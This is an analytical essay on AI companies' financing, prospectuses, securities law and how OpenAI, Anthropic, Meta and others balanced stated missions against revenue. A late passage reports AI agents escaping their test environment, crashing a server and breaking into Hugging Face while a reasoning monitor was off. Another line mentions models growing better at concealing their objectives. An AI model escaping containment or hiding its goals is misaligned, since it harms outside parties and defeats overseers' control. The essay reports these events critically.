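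Shareholders can wait longer, but a company that keeps needing new money has to care how they value its shares. Profit from another business comes with the fewest conditions. Meta can draw on advertising, and SpaceX on Starlink, its satellite internet service. According to Tunguz's *spacex s1 analysis*, Starlink had operating income of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the company's AI side lost $6.4 billion building data centers and training models. Starlink's profit could have covered about two-thirds of that loss. Musk controls SpaceX, so he can largely decide how long it keeps funding such losses.

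Suppliers also provide money. A chipmaker may help finance a customer's data center because the customer will fill it with the chipmaker's products. The Ohio campus that OpenAI is renting depends on this kind of help.

### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that will own the Pike County campus, has to pay for a planned $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines as well as the computer buildings, Deutscher reports. The first 800 MW of computing capacity should open in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW center costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including chips. At that rate, a full 10 GW campus would cost about $85 billion a year.

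In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee a $250 billion loan. The guarantee would have protected lenders to SB Energy if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) explains that the loan would have covered OpenAI's lease and some construction costs, but not chips. Adding those might have taken the total above $500 billion. Nvidia was also considering financing $350 billion of chip purchases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that critics called the structure circular because Nvidia would have been helping a customer to buy from Nvidia.

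On August 17 the companies signed a smaller deal, in which Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion and applies to the first 4.25 GW of IT power, with an option to extend it to the other 3.75 GW. If the $250 billion was for all 8 GW, most of the reduction comes from covering less of the campus. The same terms for 4.25 GW would have come to about $133 billion, so only the remaining $28 billion of the cut reflects a lower guarantee per gigawatt.

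The terms changed as well. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the new version to a car lease, in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a certain amount when the driver returns it. The guarantee works in this order:

1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
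3. If it can't, it tries to sell the property.
4. If the sale brings in too little, Nvidia pays the shortfall, up to the cap.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

If the guaranteed value of some buildings were $60 billion and SB Energy could sell them for only $45 billion, Nvidia would pay the $15 billion difference and then ask OpenAI to repay it. OpenAI's promise to repay is worth least when Nvidia would need it, because Nvidia would pay only after OpenAI had failed to pay its bills.

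In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the part of the campus it guarantees. Hess (2026) puts this exchange at the center of the deal in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*. At Epoch AI's average of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt of server power, the first set of hardware for 4.25 GW would cost about $128 billion, much of it presumably from Nvidia. Later sales could follow, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's data centers could be "upgraded repeatedly with each new generation", and a 20-year lease leaves time for several generations. Nvidia can justify the guarantee as a way to sell chips, as long as it expects the site to have some value to someone.

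The companies also own parts of one another. OpenAI had invested $500 million in SB Energy before Nvidia agreed to buy its stake.

| Company | Roles in Ohio | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Controls SB Energy, the landlord; owns shares in OpenAI, the tenant | Rent, and a higher value for both holdings |
| Nvidia | Sells the chips; guarantees part of the site's value; owns shares in SB Energy and OpenAI | Chip sales, now and at each upgrade |
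| OpenAI | Rents the campus; owns shares in SB Energy | Compute without having to own the site |

SoftBank is in the most awkward position because it has holdings in both SB Energy and its tenant, and a higher rent helps the first and hurts the second. But a 20-year lease with a famous tenant makes SB Energy easier to sell. According to Deutscher, SoftBank was reportedly planning in August to list SB Energy's shares within weeks at a valuation of up to $50 billion. SoftBank and Nvidia could therefore make money from the project years before it is finished.

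SB Energy and Nvidia can profit even if OpenAI never builds AGI, as long as somebody keeps renting or buying data centers. The consequences for OpenAI of missing a rent payment are also much clearer than those of failing to benefit humanity.

### Meta's Hyperion

Meta raised outside money for Hyperion, its Louisiana campus. The campus will have up to 11 buildings and about half the capacity of the Ohio site. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to develop the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment for about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Most of the money came from bond investors, above all the asset manager PIMCO.

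Meta will rent the finished campus from the venture. The first leases run for only four years, with options to extend, but Meta also gave a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus has lost value, it may have to pay the venture a capped amount. Nvidia is the guarantor for OpenAI in Ohio, but Meta can provide its own guarantee because bondholders trust its advertising income.

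Zuckerberg calls superintelligence Meta's primary goal, yet Meta has kept the right to leave its largest site after four years. The short lease keeps most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet, an ordinary financial motive that could explain the arrangement without implying doubt about superintelligence. The guarantee may also make leaving so expensive that Meta never does it. The bondholders are relying on Meta to keep selling ads, whether or not it builds superintelligence.

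### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic rents most of its compute and has committed to paying for much more. It amended its prospectus on November 2, 2026, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion. Nearly all of this is for compute and infrastructure over roughly the next two decades, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

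If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, and the commitments would equal about 13 years of revenue. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would come to $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of that revenue. The payments probably won't be even, and revenue has been growing fast, by 47% in that quarter alone.

Anthropic's savings won't cover its commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand. Its November share offering then raised $81.3 billion and a private sale another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if Anthropic kept all of this money, it would have $238 billion, about 27% of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. Anthropic may care about humanity's long-term good as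 much as it says, but it can't meet these commitments without also running one of the most successful businesses in the world.

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the matching program, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A company that wanted only profit could have done without such a program, so the program is slight evidence that Anthropic also pursues its mission. It may also help Anthropic recruit and keep researchers who want to give money away.

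Much of Anthropic's short-term compute may come from a competitor. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use xAI's data centers, and that either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. At that price, the deal would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, which could be most of the $5.0 billion if Anthropic classes the deal as short-term. Vigliarolo of The Register, quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), also noted that Anthropic relies on competitors for much of its computing power.

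### What companies tell the public and what they tell investors

Musk has publicly described a future of data centers in orbit and settlements on the Moon and Mars. SpaceX was far more cautious in a filing for investors, which Reuters saw before it was published. In its list of risk factors, SpaceX described its orbital computing plans as early and unproven and warned that they "may not achieve commercial viability" (Reuters, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026).

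The grand language remains in other parts of the document. The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents Grok, the company's family of AI models, as a pillar of its mission "to advance humanity's understanding of the universe". It gives 2028 as the earliest date for launching AI satellites. It also defines a "Kardashev Type II" civilization as one that uses all the energy of its star.

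Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, considered these risk factors perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely for years, thought the company played the danger down in the same document by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

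Both descriptions seem fair, because Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with itself. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which is much stronger than a warning that something "could" happen. When the shares began trading, he again stressed the danger and said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. So Musk was bolder in public than in his company's prospectus, while Amodei was more alarming in public than in Anthropic's.

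A prospectus doesn't necessarily show what a company believes. Lawyers include every risk they can think of because, as Reuters noted, risk factors also protect a company from later lawsuits. SpaceX may have warned that orbital data centers could fail while still expecting them to work. Prospectuses are also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic tells everyone else little about the risks they face, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

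The facts in a prospectus are usually more informative than the warnings, especially facts the company might have preferred to keep private. For example, SpaceX's contract to rent computers on the ground to Anthropic until May 2029 shows that it expects its ground-based business to matter for years. SpaceWar argues that SpaceX would not be doing this if it really expected to have data centers in orbit soon, and concludes that the orbital plan is a story for investors. That conclusion goes too far, because SpaceX gave 2028 only as the earliest date for the first satellites, either company can leave the contract in 90 days, and a company that believes in orbital data centers can still make money on the ground in the meantime.

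Anthropic also wrote in its amendment that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This statement is easier to check than the company's mission. Meeting the threshold would mean that Anthropic's models were greatly speeding up its research, and according to Rijo it could trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz identifies AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This fits Aguirre's argument that the technical and commercial goals are largely the same.

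In the section on the use of proceeds, a company states what it will do with the money it raises. US rules require the main purposes and an approximate amount for each, but a company without a specific plan may say so and explain why it is selling shares. Many companies write only that they will use the money for general corporate purposes. Some of the money may not reach the company. Anthropic notes on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that existing shareholders are selling some of the shares and will keep the proceeds. Even a precise statement shows only so much about a company's purpose, because a dollar from new shareholders that pays for safety research may free another dollar for advertising.

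Regular reporting may show more about a company's purpose than any single document. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the structures Anthropic has set up to protect its mission (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Public companies have to answer investors' questions every quarter, though most of those questions will probably be about money.

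### Why a mission statement rarely creates liability

An investor who sues over a false statement generally has to show that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. American courts regularly find that vague or promotional statements, which they call puffery, are not material. For example, an investor is unlikely to win a securities case by showing that a service the company called "world-class" is ordinary.

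Courts treat ethical promises similarly. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's ethics code and then resigned in 2010 over his own violations of it. Shareholders sued, and in 2017 the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against them, reasoning that such a code is inherently aspirational. It expresses what a company hopes its people will do and doesn't guarantee that they are doing it. A lawsuit based on "AGI that benefits all of humanity" would be even harder to win. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

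Many statements about data centers are too specific to be puffery but concern the future. Congress created a safe harbor for such statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It protects forecasts and statements of management's plans from private lawsuits in two main situations: when the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could prevent it from coming true, or when the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Several courts have held that good enough warnings protect a company regardless of what the speaker knew. This is why calls with investors start with a disclaimer.

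Zuckerberg's plan to build "tens of gigawatts this decade" is the sort of statement the safe harbor is meant to protect. If Meta builds only three gigawatts, shareholders will have a hard time winning a lawsuit over the statement, as long as Meta gave proper warnings.

The safe harbor does not apply to statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Congress excluded these statements because a new company has no record for investors to check. The safe harbor also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share sales, so OpenAI cannot use it while it remains private. It does not prevent the SEC from bringing a case.

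The Securities Act of 1933 also lets people who bought the shares sue the company over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. SpaceX and Anthropic therefore took more legal risk with their prospectuses than with anything their founders posted online. Once the companies were public, their forecasts could qualify for the safe harbor.

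This doesn't make a mission statement in a prospectus enforceable, because courts can still dismiss it as puffery. Judges have also long accepted, independently of the 1995 law, that specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. A company can also phrase a claim as a belief. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer. Similarly, an AI company could face liability for writing that it believes its safety testing is thorough if its own staff had just reported that it wasn't.

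The grander and vaguer a company's goal, the less legal risk it takes by announcing it. OpenAI runs almost no legal risk by promising to benefit humanity, but would run more if it said a particular building was operating when it wasn't.

### Specific false claims about AI

The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating what their AI could do, a practice sometimes called "AI washing". In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after claiming to use its clients' spending and social media data to make its AI better at picking investments, an ability it had never built. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

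Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, settled with the SEC in January 2025. It had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people helped with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's cooperation and its poor finances.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. According to the indictment, Saniger raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

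These claims were small compared with Stargate's, but each was about the present, so anyone with access to the records could check, for example, whether the drive-through orders needed a human. The cases are somewhat relevant to large builders when they describe what they have already done. If a company tells investors that a campus has 1 GW running when the meters read 400 MW, it can't defend the figure as an aspiration.

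### How companies divide their compute

The use of the chips might be better evidence of purpose, since neither lenders nor courts test a mission directly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for customers, known as inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments and models that OpenAI never released, and only a small part went to the final training runs of products such as GPT-4.5. On these figures, about 71% of OpenAI's compute spending went to work that brought in no money that year.

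Later evidence suggests that research took a smaller share of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending than it first appeared. In November 2025 TechCrunch reported on leaked documents, obtained by the writer Ed Zitron, that put OpenAI's inference spending at about $3.8 billion for 2024. If Epoch AI's estimate of research spending is right, the research share drops to 57%. The same documents put inference spending at about $8.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025, about three times the 2024 rate. Research spending was also growing. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, against revenue of $4.3 billion, although the research figure includes salaries as well as compute.

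Parekh (2026), in *AI*, charted Anthropic's quarterly results through June 2026 and found that revenue had overtaken the cost of compute. That is a sign of a healthier business, but it doesn't show how much of the compute went to research.

Computing for research is also becoming harder to separate from computing for customers, and many hours could be counted as either. In much of modern training, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers, so the chips do the same kind of work as when they answer a customer. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". When Claude runs experiments on the next Claude, the computing looks like inference, but its purpose is research. Conversations with customers can supply training data, too.

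### What research spending can and can't prove

Even when a company spends more on research than it earns, the spending is about as weak a sign of non-commercial aims as the campus itself. New drug companies do this for years in the hope of a profitable drug, and OpenAI's research could likewise be an investment in future products.

The type of research a company funds is more revealing than the amount it spends. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. This was unusually specific for a mission because it included a number and a period, though OpenAI named no outside judge and no penalty. In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI had just dissolved the team, after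 its two leaders left. Safety research has some commercial value, because customers don't want AI that misbehaves, but a company interested only in near-term revenue would be tempted to cut it first. The broken promise is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities at that time than the billions it spent on research in general.

Shortages also show a company's priorities, because giving chips to one group means taking them from another. When demand jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman published the order in which the company would share out its capacity. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by existing business customers up to the amounts OpenAI had promised them, improvements for free users, and new business demand. A company that aimed to bring AI to everyone might have put free users higher. But OpenAI put them ahead of new business customers who would have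 paid, and subscribers' money helps pay for the free service. The list didn't include research, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would take chips from its scientists to serve its customers.

For now, SpaceX has made a clearer choice by selling a large part of its computing capacity to Anthropic, which is trying to build a better model than Grok. Tunguz's figures imply that SpaceX's AI business had revenue of about $3.1 billion in 2025. At full price, the Anthropic contract brings in nearly five times as much, $15 billion a year, for compute that SpaceX could have used to train Grok. Musk may intend to spend the money on understanding the universe, and the 90-day exit would let SpaceX take the chips back quickly.

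## What companies did when mission and revenue conflicted

SpaceX never promised to keep its chips for Grok, so it broke no promise by renting them to a competitor. Better evidence of motive comes from decisions in which a company had announced a principle and could earn more by ignoring it. If a mission differs from a commercial aim only to the extent that the company gives up profit for it, outsiders can look for that lost profit in these decisions. The table lists eight of them.

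| Company and issue | What the principle required | What revenue favored | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mission wording | Work free of any need for financial return | Attracting investors who want a return | Dropped the words |
| OpenAI, profit cap | Returns above a limit go to the nonprofit | Shares with no limit | Ended the cap |
| OpenAI, model reviews | Hold a model until the safety review is done | Release at once | Delayed models at least twice |
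| Anthropic, pause pledge | Stop if safeguards fall behind | Keep up with competitors | Replaced the pledge with public goals |
| Anthropic, Mythos | Keep a dangerous tool from attackers | Sell it widely | Restricted access |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | Bar two military uses | Accept all lawful uses | Refused |
| Meta, open release | Let anyone run its best models | Keep them for its own products | Stopped releasing its best models openly |
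| Safe Superintelligence | Sell nothing before superintelligence | Sell early models | Had no product as of August 2026 |

### OpenAI's changing mission statement

American nonprofits have to describe their mission in an annual tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, points out that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether an organization still deserves its exemption. OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 contain six different wordings of its mission.

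OpenAI initially aimed to develop "digital intelligence" for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI, to spread the benefits widely and to share its plans openly.

| Tax year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Removes the part about joining a larger community and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
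| 2021 | OpenAI will build safe AI itself, where it had wanted to help the world do so |
| 2022 | Adds the word "safely" |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The last edit to OpenAI's mission statement removed the phrase about financial return and every reference to safety. Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" had appeared in every earlier tax return, but the word was there only for 2022 and 2023, although all the earlier versions mentioned safe AI in some form.

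Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and that it still plans to reach that goal mainly by trying to build safe AGI. This is partly convincing. The new sentence closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the company didn't invent it for its investors. The old phrase about financial return had also been hard to defend since 2019, when OpenAI began taking money from people who expected one, so deleting it made the tax return more accurate. The edit is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed its aims in 2024, and better evidence that they changed gradually over the years before.

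Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the edit to OpenAI's mission, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. He also argues that if the mission doesn't mention safety, it will be difficult to hold the boards accountable for safety.

### The end of the profit cap

OpenAI's early investors agreed to a limit on what they could earn, with anything beyond it going to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. The cap was meant to matter if AGI made OpenAI extremely rich.

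Investors later wanted OpenAI to remove the cap on their returns. According to Gioino, $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless the company restructured to let investors own uncapped shares. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the shares.

Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the caps added up to $500 billion. If OpenAI paid out $600 billion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the caps and would receive $156 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps but would receive only $1.3 trillion with the stake. The nonprofit also has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow that gap. The nonprofit therefore does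 better with the stake if OpenAI is merely very successful, but worse if AGI turns out to be worth as much as OpenAI expects.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, concedes one benefit, that the nonprofit's stake is now worth close to $200 billion and it can start spending that money sooner. Altman argued in a May 2025 letter to employees that a profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not once there were many competitors.

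A mission-first company that believed it had to build AGI itself might have accepted the investors' terms to avoid falling behind, but it would presumably have pressed for a higher cap before agreeing to remove it. The end of the cap is therefore some evidence that OpenAI did not put its mission first. It is stronger evidence than the change of wording, because a great deal of money may depend on the cap.

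### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. This was an unusually concrete offer to give up revenue because it specified a threshold and a consequence, although Anthropic judged its own compliance.

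Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as public goals "rather than being hard commitments". The new version added reports on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances.

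Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had come out, and their results were ambiguous too.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and now gave priority to competitiveness.
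- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The first reason resembles the trouble with the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, but it supports clearer thresholds or an outside judge better than it supports dropping the pause. Anthropic also says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, so the ambiguity had not stopped it from keeping its word. The other two reasons apply directly to the pause. If no single company can meet the requirements, a company that keeps the pledge has to stop while less careful competitors continue. Managers could think this a bad result whether they cared about safety or revenue.

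Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. By its own account, it then rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy before reaching the higher levels, where keeping its promise might have been ruinous. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as committing Anthropic to safety only if it is in the lead, and objects that Anthropic can now release a finished model without any required check.

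Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported in June that Anthropic wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a slowdown that everyone would join in case models begin building their own successors. This is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February, but the company gives up nothing until its competitors agree.

### "Not a safe AI company"

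Critics brought up the lost pledge again when Anthropic sold shares to the public. On November 18, 2026, a day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and condemns its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. One signatory is Oliver Hart, whose theory of contracts explains why people can't rely on promises that no court can check. Other signatories want AI built as fast as possible, and a few, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run or have run other AI companies.

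Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the Center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it weakened its scaling policy, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first charge is largely right, judging by Anthropic's prospectus. The second is right about the policy, but the Center's statement is wrong to use the word "quietly" for the February change, which Anthropic explained at length the same day. The third is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would also have overridden so much state law that he was unsure it was better than no bill.

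Even if all three charges are correct, they don't show that Anthropic is after profit. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That accusation is about power, which Aguirre, another signatory, suspects is the motive of the whole industry.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". She says its policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its chatbot could do now.

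### Meta's retreat from open models

For several years Meta published its strongest models' weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy. In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that this was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. A year later, in the letter on personal superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In 2026 Meta released a new leading model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights.

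Open models fit Meta's stated goal of shifting power to individuals, because a person with a copy doesn't depend on Meta. But Meta now spends so much on its models that it has a commercial reason to keep them closed, since competitors could build on open ones for free. Safety could also explain the shift toward closed models, because nobody can recall weights once they are public, and Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta would stop sharing its models if they became too dangerous.

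But openness had also suited Meta commercially. Zuckerberg wrote in a 2024 letter that Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, and that selling access to models was not its business. Meta was open when openness helped it and became less open as the drawbacks grew. This doesn't prove that the safety concern is false, but Meta has never clearly sacrificed its commercial interests for openness.

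### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On the same day that Anthropic gave up its pause pledge, Amodei met with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about another of the company's principles. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract allowed many national security uses of Claude but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by February 27. The company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on the later court opinion.

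On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on August 27. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI (Fortune, 2026). In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says the ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

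The $200 million contract was worth about a day's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might stop using Claude altogether to be safe. News reports at the time said that Hegseth had threatened the designation at the February meeting, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking.

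Anthropic could have had several commercial reasons to refuse. Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps within days. Many employees had joined because of the company's principles and might have left. Amodei also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and a company might not want to be associated with a weapon that hits the wrong target. Still, a business preparing to sell shares would not normally choose a public fight with the government that could get it labeled a security risk. Anthropic could have accepted vague wording and avoided most of the conflict.

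The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The restriction Anthropic defended against the Pentagon was therefore what remained of a broader one. Its defense of that restriction is still the best documented case of an AI company accepting a serious commercial risk for a stated principle.

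### Models held back

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. Westword reports that only about 50 companies and organizations that manage critical infrastructure were given access, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers did. The restriction may have cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon dispute, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

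Critics suspected that Anthropic wanted publicity, but a shortage of compute could also help explain the decision. The company was soon renting capacity at short notice and high prices. If it had too few chips to serve millions of Mythos users, turning them away cost it less revenue than it would have with enough chips.

Later restrictions are even weaker evidence of motive, because the government requested them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Almost any company would comply with such a request, so only the April decision, which Anthropic made by itself, can count as a sacrifice.

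Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, disclosed delays to the company's models when he testified on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

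The delays came to light in testimony, so OpenAI wasn't using them to win customers. But Kolter's account leaves out nearly all the details needed to judge how much revenue OpenAI gave up. If each delay lasted three days, it lost very little, but if one lasted three months, it may have lost billions of dollars. A commercial company also delays products that might embarrass it. And OpenAI has agreed with two state attorneys general that the committee may stop a release, so any delay since October 2025 was partly to comply with that agreement.

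OpenAI's behavior in the summer of 2026 was mixed. In July its AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that before the break-in, the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyberattack tests on July 7. Its system for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on those tests. In August, when a model called Astra seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI paused some training and testing. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. The pause must have cost OpenAI money, but it came after another company had reported a break-in to the police, when an ordinary business would also have been careful.

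### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence's founders tried to avoid conflicts between mission and revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started the company with two partners in June 2024. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the plan as having one goal, one product and one roadmap, without racing to release new models. The product was to be superintelligence, so the company would have no customers to please until it was built.

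SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with neither revenue nor a product. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake, reportedly worth $5 billion (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever*). SSI said the investment would let it expand its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August SSI had raised $7 billion, and *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) said its first product might be near.

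This weakens the claim that a company must sell products to pursue superintelligence, at least in its first two years. But $7 billion would pay for a 1 GW data center for only about ten months at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year. The company has avoided pressure to earn revenue partly by staying small, and it will need much more money if it builds on the scale of its competitors.

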